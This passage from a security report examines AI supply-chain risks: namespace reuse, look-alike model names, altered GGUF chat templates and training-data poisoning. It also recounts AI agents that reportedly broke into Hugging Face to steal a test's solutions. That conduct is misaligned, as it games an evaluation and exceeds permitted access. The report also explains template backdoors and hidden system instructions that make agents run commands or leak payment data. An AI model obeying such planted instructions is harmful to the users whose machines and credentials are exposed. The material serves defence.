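Commentators disagree about which of these failures mattered most. Forkast attributes the breach to the two flaws in the data loader. noze argues that "the chain broke on identities, not on code", and blames the shared administrator credential, the exposed signing key and the network key. The agents needed the loader flaws to enter this way, but a company that opens hundreds of thousands of strangers' datasets should expect some flaw in its loaders. noze's explanation is therefore more useful for deciding what to repair. It also explains why a problem with dataset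 previews affected the whole company.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest they were connected to the test the agents were taking, and Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models, datasets or Spaces.

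The insurer's engineers would care most about this last finding, since altered files would have reached them under the original uploader's name.

The agents had permission to change Hugging Face's own software, and they opened a pull request to test its automated build system. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that other security rules stopped any malicious change from taking effect. Hugging Face reviewed its code, compared its published packages and container images with the expected versions, and found nothing unauthorised.

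Dubach warns against reading too much into such findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Data could still have left the company even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no bulk copying of a database. The findings also come from the victim's own investigation, and noze notes that no independent forensic team has confirmed them. Still, comparing published software with known hashes is a strong test, much stronger than finding no suspicious entries in a log.

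The agents had disguised much of the data they sent out, so a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out how the data had been disguised.

### How the disclosures of 16 and 27 July differ

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the malicious dataset had run code on a worker in two ways, through the template and through "a remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like the old loading scripts. The timeline of 27 July instead described the first flaw as the HDF5 file reference, and only the template as a way to run code.

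The later version is more reliable because Hugging Face had by then gone through the actions one by one, and the HDF Group agrees that the HDF5 files ran no code. Banning scripts from datasets would not have prevented the theft of the worker's secrets, though other companies that read only the first disclosure might conclude that such a ban had made them safe.

The earlier description still appears in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* and in trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*.

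The two documents differ in other ways, mainly because the investigation had progressed. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the agents and was still assessing whether they had reached customer data. It said its software supply chain was clean, which later findings supported, but that statement gave no indication that the agents had been able to write to its source code.

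### The repairs and the boundaries they restore

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the loader, but most of its repairs dealt with what an intruder could do after getting past the loader. The table combines the list of repairs in the first disclosure with ZenML's longer one.

| Repair | Boundary it restores |
|---|---|
| Closed the route by which a dataset could read local files | Between an uploaded dataset and the worker's own files |
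| Stopped evaluating templates in dataset configurations | Between the uploader's settings and code on the worker |
| Blocked the metadata service for all containers | Between a container and the identity of its node |
| Tightened the rules about which containers a cluster will start | Between a container and the node's disk |
| Gave each cluster its own credentials | Between one internal cluster and another |
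| Replaced keys, tokens and passwords | Between the company and anyone who still held a stolen copy |
| Rebuilt the compromised clusters | Between the company and any hidden access the agents had left behind |

The third repair is close to what Wiz recommended for hosted inference in 2024. ZenML's account suggests that Hugging Face was already using the newer version of the metadata service when the agents reached it, so the newer version alone was not enough. Hugging Face also had to block containers from accessing the service.

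Replacing credentials was a large job because Hugging Face included clusters that the agents had not directly accessed, which was sensible given how many stolen secrets the first search had missed. Where it could, the company also replaced permanent credentials with an identity that the system issues to each program as it runs. IMDA, the Singapore government's technology regulator, gave similar advice after the incident and recommended changing access tokens regularly. As a precaution, Hugging Face also asked its users to replace their tokens.

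The company also changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. During the intrusion, several monitoring systems had detected the activity and an AI-based tool had connected their signals, but the tool rated the danger too low to call anyone in. A faster response gives an intruder less time to look for the next boundary to cross, although it doesn't restore one that has failed. On 11 July, an early response could have stopped the agents while they still had only one worker.

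### Isolating the workers

Even after the repairs, Hugging Face still has to open strangers' files, and new formats will bring new flaws. One way to prepare is to give the process that opens a file access to as little sensitive data as possible.

A preview service could do this with two processes. The first, with no credentials or network access, would convert a copy of the dataset into plain rows. The second would hold the credentials and handle storage, but would never open the original file. A malicious HDF5 file could still make the first process read its own disk, but that disk would contain nothing valuable. The second process would have to treat the rows as untrusted, but checking a simple table is much easier than safely interpreting every uploaded format.

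The conversion service that HiddenLayer examined could have worked the same way. Hosted inference is harder to divide, because the model has to stay in memory to process requests, and its code has access to every request a user sends. Each customer's models therefore need their own environment.

Containers may not separate customers well enough. All containers on a machine normally share its operating system kernel, and iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that kernel flaws let attackers escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker would need to break through another layer. But the agents in July got out of their container mainly by using credentials, and a virtual machine with the same credentials and internal network access would not have stopped them for long.

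A hub therefore needs to limit its workers' credentials as well as sandbox the workers. ZenML counts short-lived credentials and narrow trust boundaries among the main priorities for defenders. A worker that previews datasets, for example, might get a credential that expires after one job and can read only that job's dataset. An uploader who stole it could read only their own upload.

Such precautions are expensive, and starting a fresh environment for every file slows previews, which matters on a hub with so many datasets. A hub might reasonably process simple formats such as CSV on shared workers and save the strictest isolation for formats that can refer to other files or need complicated software to open. It could also refuse to preview some formats, as Hugging Face once did with datasets that had loading scripts.

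Smaller companies can have the same problem without running a hub. The HDF Group's warning covers any service that processes HDF5 files from users, public repositories, automated pipelines or AI agents. Suppose the insurer sets up a nightly job that downloads new public datasets, converts them and stores them beside its claim letters. Like a hub's processing worker, the job opens strangers' files with the company's credentials, probably with nobody watching.

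## Model names that can pass to a new owner

The insurer's programs download models and datasets from Hugging Face by name, so whoever controls a name chooses the files that the programs receive at crossing 3. If an owner gives up a name, a stranger may be able to register it and gain control without breaking into an account.

### How a library turns a name into files

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, explain the problem with a fictional company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. They work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When a program loads DentalAI/toothfAIry, roughly the following happens:

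1. The library sends the name to the hub and, unless told otherwise, asks for the branch called "main", which holds the current version.
2. The hub looks for an account called DentalAI, then for a model called toothfAIry under it.
3. If the owner has moved the model, the hub replies with the new address and the library goes there. If the model doesn't exist, the hub returns an error.
4. The hub works out which version "main" currently points to, and the library downloads its files.

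A model's name identifies an account and a label that the account's owner chose, but it doesn't identify the files. Hugging Face doesn't let two accounts have the same name at once, but a name can pass from one person to another, and a program that uses the name can't detect the change.

### How a stranger can inherit a name

Saraf and Balassiano found that when someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name.

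Suppose DentalAI deletes its account. Programs that load its model, toothfAIry, fail with an error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry. The programs load it and start working again, so the engineers may think the problem has been fixed.

According to SC Media, an attack that follows a transfer is less likely to arouse suspicion because there may be no downtime. Suppose a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the DentalAI account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so nobody has to change their code. But once an attacker registers DentalAI and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's files.

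Keeping the unused account and leaving it empty would have been safer than closing it, although the companies in this example did nothing careless and closing it seemed sensible. Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names, according to a reply on its behalf in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*.

### Tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, lets customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can run there. Saraf and Balassiano searched the catalogue for models whose authors no longer existed on Hugging Face, and found several that Google still listed as verified.

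The researchers registered one of the missing authors' names and uploaded a model with the old name and a reverse shell inside. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They then removed the malicious code from the repository.

Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry also offered models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers repeated the test there and obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs a deployed model. An attacker could have used these permissions to get into a customer's Azure environment.

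Customers who pick a model from Google's or Microsoft's catalogue may never visit Hugging Face. They rely on the cloud company's reputation, but the files still come from whoever holds the name on Hugging Face. Google's check mark covered whether a model would run, but not who now controlled it.

Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them popular. One project used such a name as its default setting, so people could load the model without choosing it. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, also offered several of the vulnerable models. Like Nguyen and colleagues' counts of flagged models, these findings show possible exposure but not actual use.

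### How the companies responded

The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them on Vertex AI.

This closes most of the gap. But if an attacker registers a name a few hours after its owner gives it up, a scan that looks only for missing authors will find an author and raise no alarm. A catalogue could avoid this by recording the hash of the version it verified and deploying only that version.

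Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face about the risk. They describe no fix by either company, and when they published their findings in September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face still releases the names of deleted accounts. The March 2025 version of its *Repository Settings* specifies who may transfer a repository. For example, moving one between organisations requires administrator rights in the first and at least write access in the second. The document contains no rule about the name left behind, so developers should assume that a stranger can still register a freed name.

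Reserving every freed name forever would be the simplest fix, but it would prevent some legitimate changes. MaxwellMeyer described one such case on Hugging Face's forum, having named a personal account PramaLLC and later needed that name for a company's organisation page. Hugging Face renamed the account to free the name. A hub could instead reserve only names whose models other people had used, and review exceptions by hand.

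### Pinning a version by its hash

Users don't have to wait for the hub to change its rules. They can pin a model by adding the hash of one exact version to the request:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "DentalAI/toothfAIry",
    revision="9c1e7b40d2f85a63e0b71c4d98f2a6573be01d8c",
)
```

The long string is the version's commit hash. If a stranger takes over DentalAI and uploads a different model, the new repository has no version with this hash, and loading fails. If the stranger uploads the complete original history, the hash exists but refers to the original files. A pinned request should therefore return either the files the engineer chose or an error.

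An error is inconvenient, but engineers can see from it that something has happened to the model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that companies with important systems scan and check each model, then keep their own copy, so that they can continue to use it if the original disappears.

Pinning works only with a commit hash, because the repository's owner can move version labels such as "v1.0" to different files. A program that requests "v1.0" gets whatever files that label points to at the time. An example in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists the labels of a dataset called The Stack, where "main", "v1.1.a1" and "v1.0" each point to a different commit hash.

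Pinning also protects users if an attacker steals the rightful owner's account, or if the owner makes a malicious change after publication, as in a campaign that Düzgün reported in November 2026.

It has several limits:

- The chosen version may already be malicious, and the hash doesn't show who made it. Identifying the maker is a job for signatures.
- Each request needs its own pin. A program may load a model, its tokenizer (which splits text into pieces the model can process) and a dataset with three separate commands. If only the model has a pin, the other two can still change.
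- A pin doesn't cover files that the model's code downloads. In the fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found, for example, it would have fixed loader.py but not the malware that loader.py fetched from elsewhere.
- The hub has to serve the version that the user asked for. If an intruder controls the hub's storage, the user is protected only if a program on their own machine checks the files against known hashes.

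Pinned users also miss fixes. If DentalAI corrects an error in its model or replaces a pickle file with safetensors, they keep the old version until somebody changes the hash. That person should review the new version first, because otherwise pinning only delays whatever the owner publishes. The insurer can manage this for its one language model, but a company with dozens of models needs to make these reviews and updates part of someone's job.

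### How rarely developers pin

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel found 1,668 repositories that used Hugging Face's libraries among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. They ran a program that read the code without executing it to find requests that lacked a commit hash. They counted branch names and version labels as unsafe.

Only two of the 1,668 repositories were rated safe. Another 48 were partially safe, and 1,618 (97 percent) were unsafe. The researchers' headline figure of 99 percent includes the partially safe ones. They counted 15,320 vulnerable files across about 1,100 organisations.

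The danger is probably somewhat smaller than the result suggests. A program that only reads code may miss a hash that comes from a settings file or a variable, or fail to detect that a company redirects all downloads to its own checked copies. Popular open-source repositories also contain many tests and tutorials, where a missing pin matters less than in a system that handles claim letters. Developers may also reasonably leave the choice of version to their users.

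None of this is likely to raise the number of safe repositories from two to several hundred. The lack of hash checks in Nguyen and colleagues' study also suggests that few repositories are safe. The most likely reason is convenience, since people copy the shortest command that loads a model, which contains only the model's name.

Hinds and Kammel have added a check for missing pins to Bandit, one of the tools Siddiq and colleagues used, so a team that already runs Bandit can find its unpinned requests with little extra effort. Saraf and Balassiano suggest also searching for model names in comments and default settings, where people tend to overlook them.

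### Names that only look familiar

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that resembles a trusted one and hopes people will choose it by mistake, so they don't need to wait for the trusted name to become free. Pinning doesn't help, because the user pins the wrong model.

An attacker can imitate either the account name or the model name in Hugging Face's two-part names. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper about detecting such imitations, gives the example qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased. The model name matches that of Google's well-known BERT model, but the account name has a "q" in place of each "g", so people who check only the part after the slash would see nothing wrong.

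Researchers at two Chinese universities measured how common such names are and presented their results in June 2025. They compared model names with the 100 most downloaded models and dataset names with the 100 top trending datasets, and they also examined organisations.

| | Examined | Suspected look-alikes | Closer assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
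| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of deliberate impersonation, based on a sample |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

If the 10.4 percent figure is accurate, only about 160 of the 1,574 models are suspicious, or roughly one in 6,000 of those examined. But the comparison would miss imitations of any model outside the top 100.

A similar name is weaker evidence of an attack for a model than for an ordinary software package. Developers often publish models whose names differ only by a number or word indicating size or version. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, warns that conventional detection methods will miss attacks that exploit this practice.

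*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes the fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The most popular was called MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, which is a plausible name for a model that someone might want for a quick test, not a misspelling.

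The repository contained no working model. If a user loaded it with trust_remote_code switched on, its Python code installed a cryptocurrency miner. The miner disguised itself as a Linux system process, restarted whenever someone stopped it and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The attacker was apparently targeting people who run models on servers with powerful GPUs, which are also useful for mining.

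Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, one copy was still online under another account. After a look-alike is removed, the attacker needs only a new account and another plausible name to start again.

Copying a genuine model is just as easy. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a command that duplicates any public model or dataset into the user's own account. People need this for ordinary work, such as keeping a copy they can modify. The duplicate doesn't include the original's detailed version history, so a visitor can't conclude much from a short history.

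### Download counts as a sign of trust

Attackers know that someone choosing between two similar names will often take the one with more downloads. The fake OpenAI repository had a description copied almost word for word from the real one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it recorded 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer considered "almost certainly artificially inflated".

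The most popular fake Qwen2 model had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security cautioned that this was not the number of infected servers, and the other evidence suggests a smaller operation. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later.

Even a download count that nobody has inflated mainly measures how often programs request a model, which can happen without anyone examining it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that SpanBERT, then the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face, had 6.9 million downloads a month but no model card, the page that normally documents a model.

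An attacker who takes over a freed name doesn't need to fake popularity. The lack of likes on Saraf and Balassiano's replacement model on Hugging Face might have made a visitor suspicious, but programs that already used the name didn't check its page.

When choosing a model, an engineer can rely more on the account that published it than on its download count. Hugging Face verifies an organisation by checking that it controls a specific web domain, which is much harder to fake than a download. The engineer can also follow the link to the model from the developer's own website, then pin the version they find there.

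## GGUF files with altered chat templates, November 2026

In late November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün, of the Malspark project, found five malicious language models on Hugging Face. They were GGUF files, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer, and the attackers had altered the chat template, a short script inside each file. The attackers had not stolen an account or taken over a name, and the models used no pickle or Python files.

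### What a GGUF file contains

Most large language models don't fit on a home computer in their original form. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight less precisely. A model with nine billion weights takes up about 18 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4.5 GB at four bits.

Developers usually release the full-precision weights and leave quantization to volunteers, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who downloads a volunteer's version has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. In April 2026, about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories contained GGUF files.

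A GGUF file holds everything needed to run the model. The specification from ggml, the software project behind the format, puts the parts in this order:

1. The header identifies the format and gives the number of tensors and metadata entries.
2. The metadata is a list of labelled values, such as the model's name, its architecture and its chat template.
3. The tensor table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the file.
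4. The tensors themselves follow, after some padding. These are the weights.

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio use a GGUF file's tensor table to find the weights and ignore anything after the last tensor. Someone can therefore add data to the end of the file without changing how the model behaves. This wouldn't work with safetensors, because its loader rejects any file whose listed tensors don't exactly fill the data section.

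### Why the file includes a script

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. Developers train it with markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Every family of models has its own markers, and the chat template is a script that turns a list of messages into text with the right ones. A model works less well, or fails, if the markers are wrong.

Fixed patterns would be enough for simple conversations, and llama.cpp once had a handful built in. But templates now also have to handle images, reasoning and descriptions of the tools a model can use. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. Because the template is a script that comes with the model, a chat program can run a new model without an update.

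Chat templates are written in Jinja2, the language that the intruders used against Hugging Face's dataset worker in July. Jinja2 has loops and conditions, so every chat program needs an interpreter for it. The weights in a GGUF file are plain data, but the template contains instructions from the uploader that run on the user's machine before every reply.

One danger is that a template might escape from its interpreter. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models from Python, let a template run any code. Version 0.2.72 fixed it. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) reports that a similar flaw appeared in 2026 in SGLang, a program for serving models, although JFrog describes the llama-cpp-python flaw as the only publicly known case.

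A template can also do harm without escaping. It writes the text that the model reads, so it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. An attacker would usually add them as a system message, the part of a conversation where an operator gives the model standing instructions, which models are trained to prioritize.

### Sixteen months of warnings

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025) described this attack. Researchers at Pillar Security altered the template of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini so that the model added malicious code when someone asked for a web page but answered other requests normally. They also found that Hugging Face's website displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean file first and an altered one after it.

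Pillar Security had told Hugging Face about the problem in June. Hugging Face replied that it was a matter of how the website displays templates, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate changes. LM Studio replied that users were responsible for choosing models they could trust.

Fogel and colleagues then tested such an attack on 18 models. The altered template instructed the models to give subtly wrong answers whenever a question included the words "please answer precisely", and average accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 15 percent. Without those words, the altered template produced text identical to the original's, so ordinary testing would not have detected the change.

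In another experiment, an AI agent bought goods from a mock online shop. The altered template took effect when the payment form appeared, and in all four trials the agent sent the test card's details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase as usual. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models the researchers uploaded.

*BadTemplate* (2026) described similar attacks that respond to a chosen word or sentence. Hodgkinson, of the software company Splunk, had looked for real cases in early 2026 by examining templates from about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face, and found none. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* called the attack a "plausible but currently unexploited risk", which was a fair conclusion at the time.

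### Two campaigns

The five models that Düzgün found came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The download figures are from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two "uncensored" models | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Program hidden in the file | Yes | No |
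| When the template added instructions | Before every reply | When the user's message contained "What is" |
| What the instructions asked for | A command at the start of each reply, for the user to run | An agent's help in downloading and running a script |

Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected developers to release, presumably to attract searches later. The other two received GGUF files on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows program after the last tensor. The program did not run, because software that loads a model never reads that part of the file. The chat templates were still clean.

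On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command line. If the user ran it, the command extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

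The timdedid models instead targeted AI agents that can run commands. Their template added a fake system instruction to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged neither group. Mir2k had compressed one copy of the Windows program, which removed the patterns that scanners look for, and had appended half a megabyte of filler to the other. Hugging Face also scans only files smaller than 2 GB, according to its documentation as cited in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). A nine-billion-weight model, such as one of Mir2k's, is usually larger than that even after quantization. The timdedid files contained no malicious program for scanners to find, only a few sentences of text.

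### A harmless template that changed later

Someone who read Mir2k's templates on 25 November would have correctly found nothing wrong with them, but that finding would have been out of date a day later. A hub's scan result also applies only to the version scanned. Users who had pinned the earlier version would still have had a dormant Windows program on their disk, but the model wouldn't have output instructions to run anything.

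The delay limited the attack, because everyone who downloaded the models before 26 November got the program without the command that starts it, and the attack could reach them only if they downloaded the file again. But it also gave the models a few days to collect downloads while behaving normally.

An inspection could have found the Windows program before the templates changed, but only by reading the end of the file. Hodgkinson's scan read only about the first 20 MB of each file, where the metadata is. That was enough to study templates and made it practical to examine so many models, but the scan could not have found a program stored several gigabytes later.

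### Acting on what a model writes

A command in a chat window does nothing until someone runs it, and then it runs with that person's access to files, passwords and the company network. A model's output therefore crosses a trust boundary whenever a person or an agent acts on it. This is part of crossing 7, where the people who deploy a model begin to rely on its output.

The usual defences don't work well against altered templates. Running the template in a restricted interpreter doesn't help, because templates normally add text to the prompt. Filters that check the user's message for malicious instructions miss the template's text because it is added after the filter has run.

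Fogel and colleagues also tested defences that change the prompt, including one that warned the model against following injected instructions. For Mistral-8B, this warning reduced the attack's success rate from 83 percent to 36 percent, but the model could no longer complete any of its ordinary tasks.

A user might notice Mir2k's attack, because a model that starts its answer to a cooking question with a PowerShell command looks broken. The danger is greater when the user has asked for help with their computer, because they expect to see a command.

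An agent may run the command without asking anyone. Whether the timdedid attack worked would have depended on the agent's permissions and on whether the model obeyed, and small Qwen3 models may not obey reliably. In one test by Fogel and colleagues, hidden instructions succeeded in 19 percent of cases with the larger Qwen3-8B, compared with 61 and 69 percent for two other models. When Qwen3-8B failed to follow the instructions, it was mostly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it refused.

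The attack might be more dangerous with more capable models, because they follow instructions more reliably, including an attacker's. When Fogel and colleagues asked for wrong answers, a Llama model with one billion weights gave the right answer 19 percent of the time, while one with 70 billion did so 0.2 percent of the time.

Limiting what an agent can reach is therefore safer than relying on the model to ignore bad instructions. ThreatRoundup recommends running local agents in a disposable virtual machine with none of the user's real accounts on it. If the insurer's engineers let a coding agent use the command line on their laptops, a single altered template could give an attacker access to the company's cloud credentials.

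### How rare these models are

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's scan contained GGUF files. Five of those were malicious, or about one in 45,000. The true rate may be higher, since the scan could count only what it recognised as malicious, and other scans have produced quite different numbers.

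| Scan | GGUF models or repositories | Main focus | Dangerous ones found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson, early 2026 | 156,838 | Unusual templates, and differences from the one shown online | None |
| *Canary*, 2026 | About 185,000 | Templates that run code or change the model's behaviour | 24 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 | Altered templates and data after the last tensor | 5 |

*Canary*, an audit of GGUF templates, found 20 that tried to run code and four that changed the model's behaviour without running any. The code would run only in a program with a flaw like the one in llama-cpp-python. One of the four added a link to the conversation and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. That template was in a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment.

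Those four templates amount to about one in 46,000, close to Düzgün's rate. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the one repository that *Canary* names isn't among Düzgün's five.

The risk also depends on which models a person downloads. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models with such labels on Hugging Face in July. Five out of 6,500 would be one in 1,300, but this is a rough figure because the number of such models has probably changed since July and not all of them are GGUF files. People who want an uncensored model usually can't get one from the original developer, so they are more likely to rely on a stranger.

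### What Hugging Face and Ollama did

By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. Their combined downloads had reached 2,807, up from 2,428 the day before. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers who had read the report.

Düzgün's report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the headline refers to more than 2,400 victims. Loading one of the models doesn't infect a computer, and nobody knows how many users or agents ran the commands.

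A copy of the timdedid model was still available in Ollama's own model library on 29 November. Cornelißen confirmed from the file's hash that it was identical to the malicious one on Hugging Face. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads. Removing a model from one hub does not remove it from others, or from the computers of people who already have it.

Neither Cornelißen nor Faisal describes any change to how Hugging Face checks templates. Users can check templates themselves because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the template in a GGUF file with the one the original developer published. An added instruction shows up as extra lines, but so does every legitimate change, and many organisations customise their templates. A company that uses only a few models could review each difference by hand. It could also store an approved template separately and have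 llama.cpp use it instead of the one in the downloaded file.

Düzgün published gguf-radar, a tool that checks for suspicious templates and for data after the last tensor, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Cornelißen, who hadn't tested it, advised people to read its code before running it, preferably in isolation, because its repository was only two days old.

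## Poisoned examples in shared training data

Anyone who opened one of Mir2k's altered chat templates could read the instruction the attacker had added. Poisoning training data leaves nothing as easy to read, because training turns the data into billions of numbers. The finished model can then do what the attacker wanted without a malicious file or script. This attack happens at crossing 6, where other people's examples shape a model's behaviour.

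The simplest form of data poisoning is to attach false labels. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, imagines a data collector who labels pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets, so that a model trained on them makes the same mistake. Ordinary testing would probably reveal this, but it is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.

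Suppose a fraudster adds several hundred letters to the public dataset that the insurer uses. They look like normal claim letters, but each contains the phrase "as my late uncle advised" and has the label "urgent", whatever the letter is about. Because the phrase always comes with that label, the model learns during training to label any letter containing it "urgent". This barely affects accuracy on other letters, which don't contain the phrase, so the insurer's engineers test the model on ordinary letters and find that it works well. The fraudster then includes the phrase in a claim, and the claim goes to the front of the queue.

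Researchers have tried many kinds of trigger. In one of Lohn's examples, a particular pair of eyeglasses fooled a face-recognition system. In another, letter combinations such as "cf" and "bb" controlled whether a language model classified a review as positive, and the backdoor could survive retraining on new data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers scattered the trigger across a conversation or made fine-tuning the model set off the backdoor.

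### Image datasets that are lists of web addresses

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get that access and found two cheap ways.

The first, split-view poisoning, affects datasets whose maintainers publish web addresses but not the images at those addresses. Copying billions of images would be expensive, and might raise privacy or copyright problems. The attack works like this:

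1. The maintainers collect image addresses and captions from the web and publish them as a list.
2. The owner of one of the websites stops paying for its domain name, which expires.
3. An attacker buys the domain and puts a different image at the old address.
4. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's image with the original caption.

The maintainers and the people who train on the dataset therefore see different images, although the list hasn't changed. Hugging Face's model names have a similar weakness, where a program keeps requesting a name after a stranger has taken it over.

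Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. In August 2022, they checked which expired domains were for sale and how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
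| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for about $60 by buying expired domains that had hosted them. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for $1,000.

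The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of the images under their control. They found more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. Their server returned a "not found" error each time, so they did not alter anyone's data.

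An attacker can't edit the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose to replace images whose captions are useful. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000. All the replaced images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack aimed to make the model misclassify one particular picture and succeeded 60 percent of the time. Another version, which aimed to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

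The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In CC-3M, one domain had changed hands and returned different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. The search was harder in LAION-400M, where about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, mostly for reasons unrelated to any attack. The researchers checked a few thousand of the domains and found nothing malicious, though a check of that size could have missed a careful attacker.

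### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The other attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic copies of a website that anyone can edit. Wikipedia is the main example. It asks people not to crawl the live site and publishes complete snapshots instead. Many developers train language models on these snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT.

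Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. But at the time of the study, English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict when the process would reach a particular article:

*predicted time = start of this snapshot + time it took to reach the article last time*

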